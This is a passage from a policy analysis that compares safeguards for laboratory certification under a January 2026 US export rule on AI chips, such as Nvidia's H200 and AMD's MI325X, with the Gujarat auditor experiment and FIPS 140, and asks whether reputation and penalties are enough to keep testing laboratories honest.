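
### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Gujarat experiment | FIPS 140 | January 2026 chip rule |
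|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | State certificate | Required, to ISO/IEC 17025 | Not required |
| Choice of laboratory or auditor | Random | Vendor | Exporter |
| Payment | Flat fee from a central fund | Vendor pays | Exporter pays |
| Check on the work | Repeat of 20% of readings | Government review of reports | "Routine" checks, with no method or rate |
| Publication | Reports go to the regulator | Public list of certificates | None required |
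| Sanction for bad work | Lower pay, possible loss of certificate | Possible loss of accreditation | Disqualification, and general penalties for false statements |

Accreditation would mainly improve competence. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory must show that its methods work, estimate its measurement errors and identify pressures on its impartiality. When it reports that a product passes, it must also explain how it treated results close to the limit, which would be useful for AMD's MI325X. But the standard allows the customer to choose and pay the laboratory. Accreditation covers particular tests, and BIS has not named a test, so each laboratory would have to write its own method for measuring total processing performance (TPP) and persuade assessors to accept it.

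Random assignment would remove the threat that a laboratory could lose the exporter's business, provided that several laboratories could do the work. With only one or two, the exporter would know which laboratory to expect. BIS could draw a name from a list of approved laboratories and keep the pairing for a year or more. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and a chip laboratory would need time to sign confidentiality agreements, obtain the right boards and study the engineering files.

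A pooled payment system would have to avoid the legal ban on licence fees, perhaps by having exporters pay a set price into an account managed by an outside body. A simpler step would be to require payment before the test, so that the exporter couldn't withhold money after a failure. New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to a similar rule in 2008. The price would also have to cover the work. If laboratories competed on price while BIS left the sample size open, the cheapest offer would probably come from the laboratory that planned to test the fewest chips.

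**Repeat testing** needs no new law, because the rule already lets BIS make its own checks. If a second laboratory retested 20 per cent of a sample of 295 chips, those 59 chips would take at most 118 hours on one test station, or about 12 hours on ten, assuming two hours per board as before.

A second laboratory would have to compare individual chips to catch a first one that had invented its results. H200s differ slightly, for example in how much power their memory uses. If the first laboratory had recorded the power, clock speed and serial number of each chip, the second could check whether the same chips gave unusually high or low readings. Invented readings would be unlikely to match. The chip rule doesn't require the laboratory to record or submit any readings, so BIS would have to add that requirement. Disguised control chips, similar to the control samples that chemical weapons inspectors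 use, would be another way to test the laboratory.

Publishing results lets customers and officials compare laboratories. NIST's public list shows which laboratory tested each validated module, and BIS could similarly publish how often each laboratory fails the chips it tests. A laboratory that never failed a shipment wouldn't necessarily be lax, because Nvidia's shipments should pass, but it would be lax if it also passed the control chips.

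Laboratories face more liability than the sanctions in the chip rule suggest. The general export regulations forbid false statements to BIS even when they are made through another person, so a laboratory can break the law even when the exporter files the certificate. The civil penalty can be as high as twice the value of the transaction, or $540 million for a $270 million shipment, and criminal penalties include up to 20 years in prison. But it would be difficult to prove that a certificate was false, because a laboratory that had switched on one board and checked the datasheet could argue that this was all BIS had asked for.

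### Do reputation and penalties already do the job?

A defender of the rule can fairly say that the American chip market differs greatly from the audit market in Gujarat. A large US testing company depends on its reputation with thousands of customers, so a scandal over one certificate could cost it far more than any exporter pays. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in concentrated markets, and even in Gujarat they found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

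The exporter has much to lose as well. In 2023 the American hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million over sales to Huawei. BIS can also stop a company from exporting. Licensed sales to China make up so little of Nvidia's revenue that the company would be foolish to risk the rest by hiding better chips among its H200s.

These arguments are convincing for Nvidia, but less so for a distributor or a new server maker, which has a smaller business to protect and may handle chips from several sources. The rule lets all of them choose their own laboratory.

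Reputation has also failed in larger American markets. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's biggest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after fraud at its client Enron came to light. Enron had paid it about $52 million in 2000, well under 1 per cent of Andersen's revenue, so by the calculation above Andersen should have been strict. But Enron was a huge client for the Houston partners who handled its account, and they had more to lose from angering it than the firm as a whole did. A chip-testing unit inside a large laboratory could be in the same position.

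Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Penalties deter only if someone is likely to discover the offence. Gujarat could already withdraw dishonest auditors' certificates, yet the auditors kept reporting false figures until someone repeated their measurements. BIS has not said how often it makes its own checks.

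The choice of laboratory also matters more for the MI325X than for the H200, because the MI325X is so close to the TPP limit that its certificate depends on AMD's stated clock speed. A laboratory that AMD's exporter chose and could replace would have a reason not to ask for proof of that speed.
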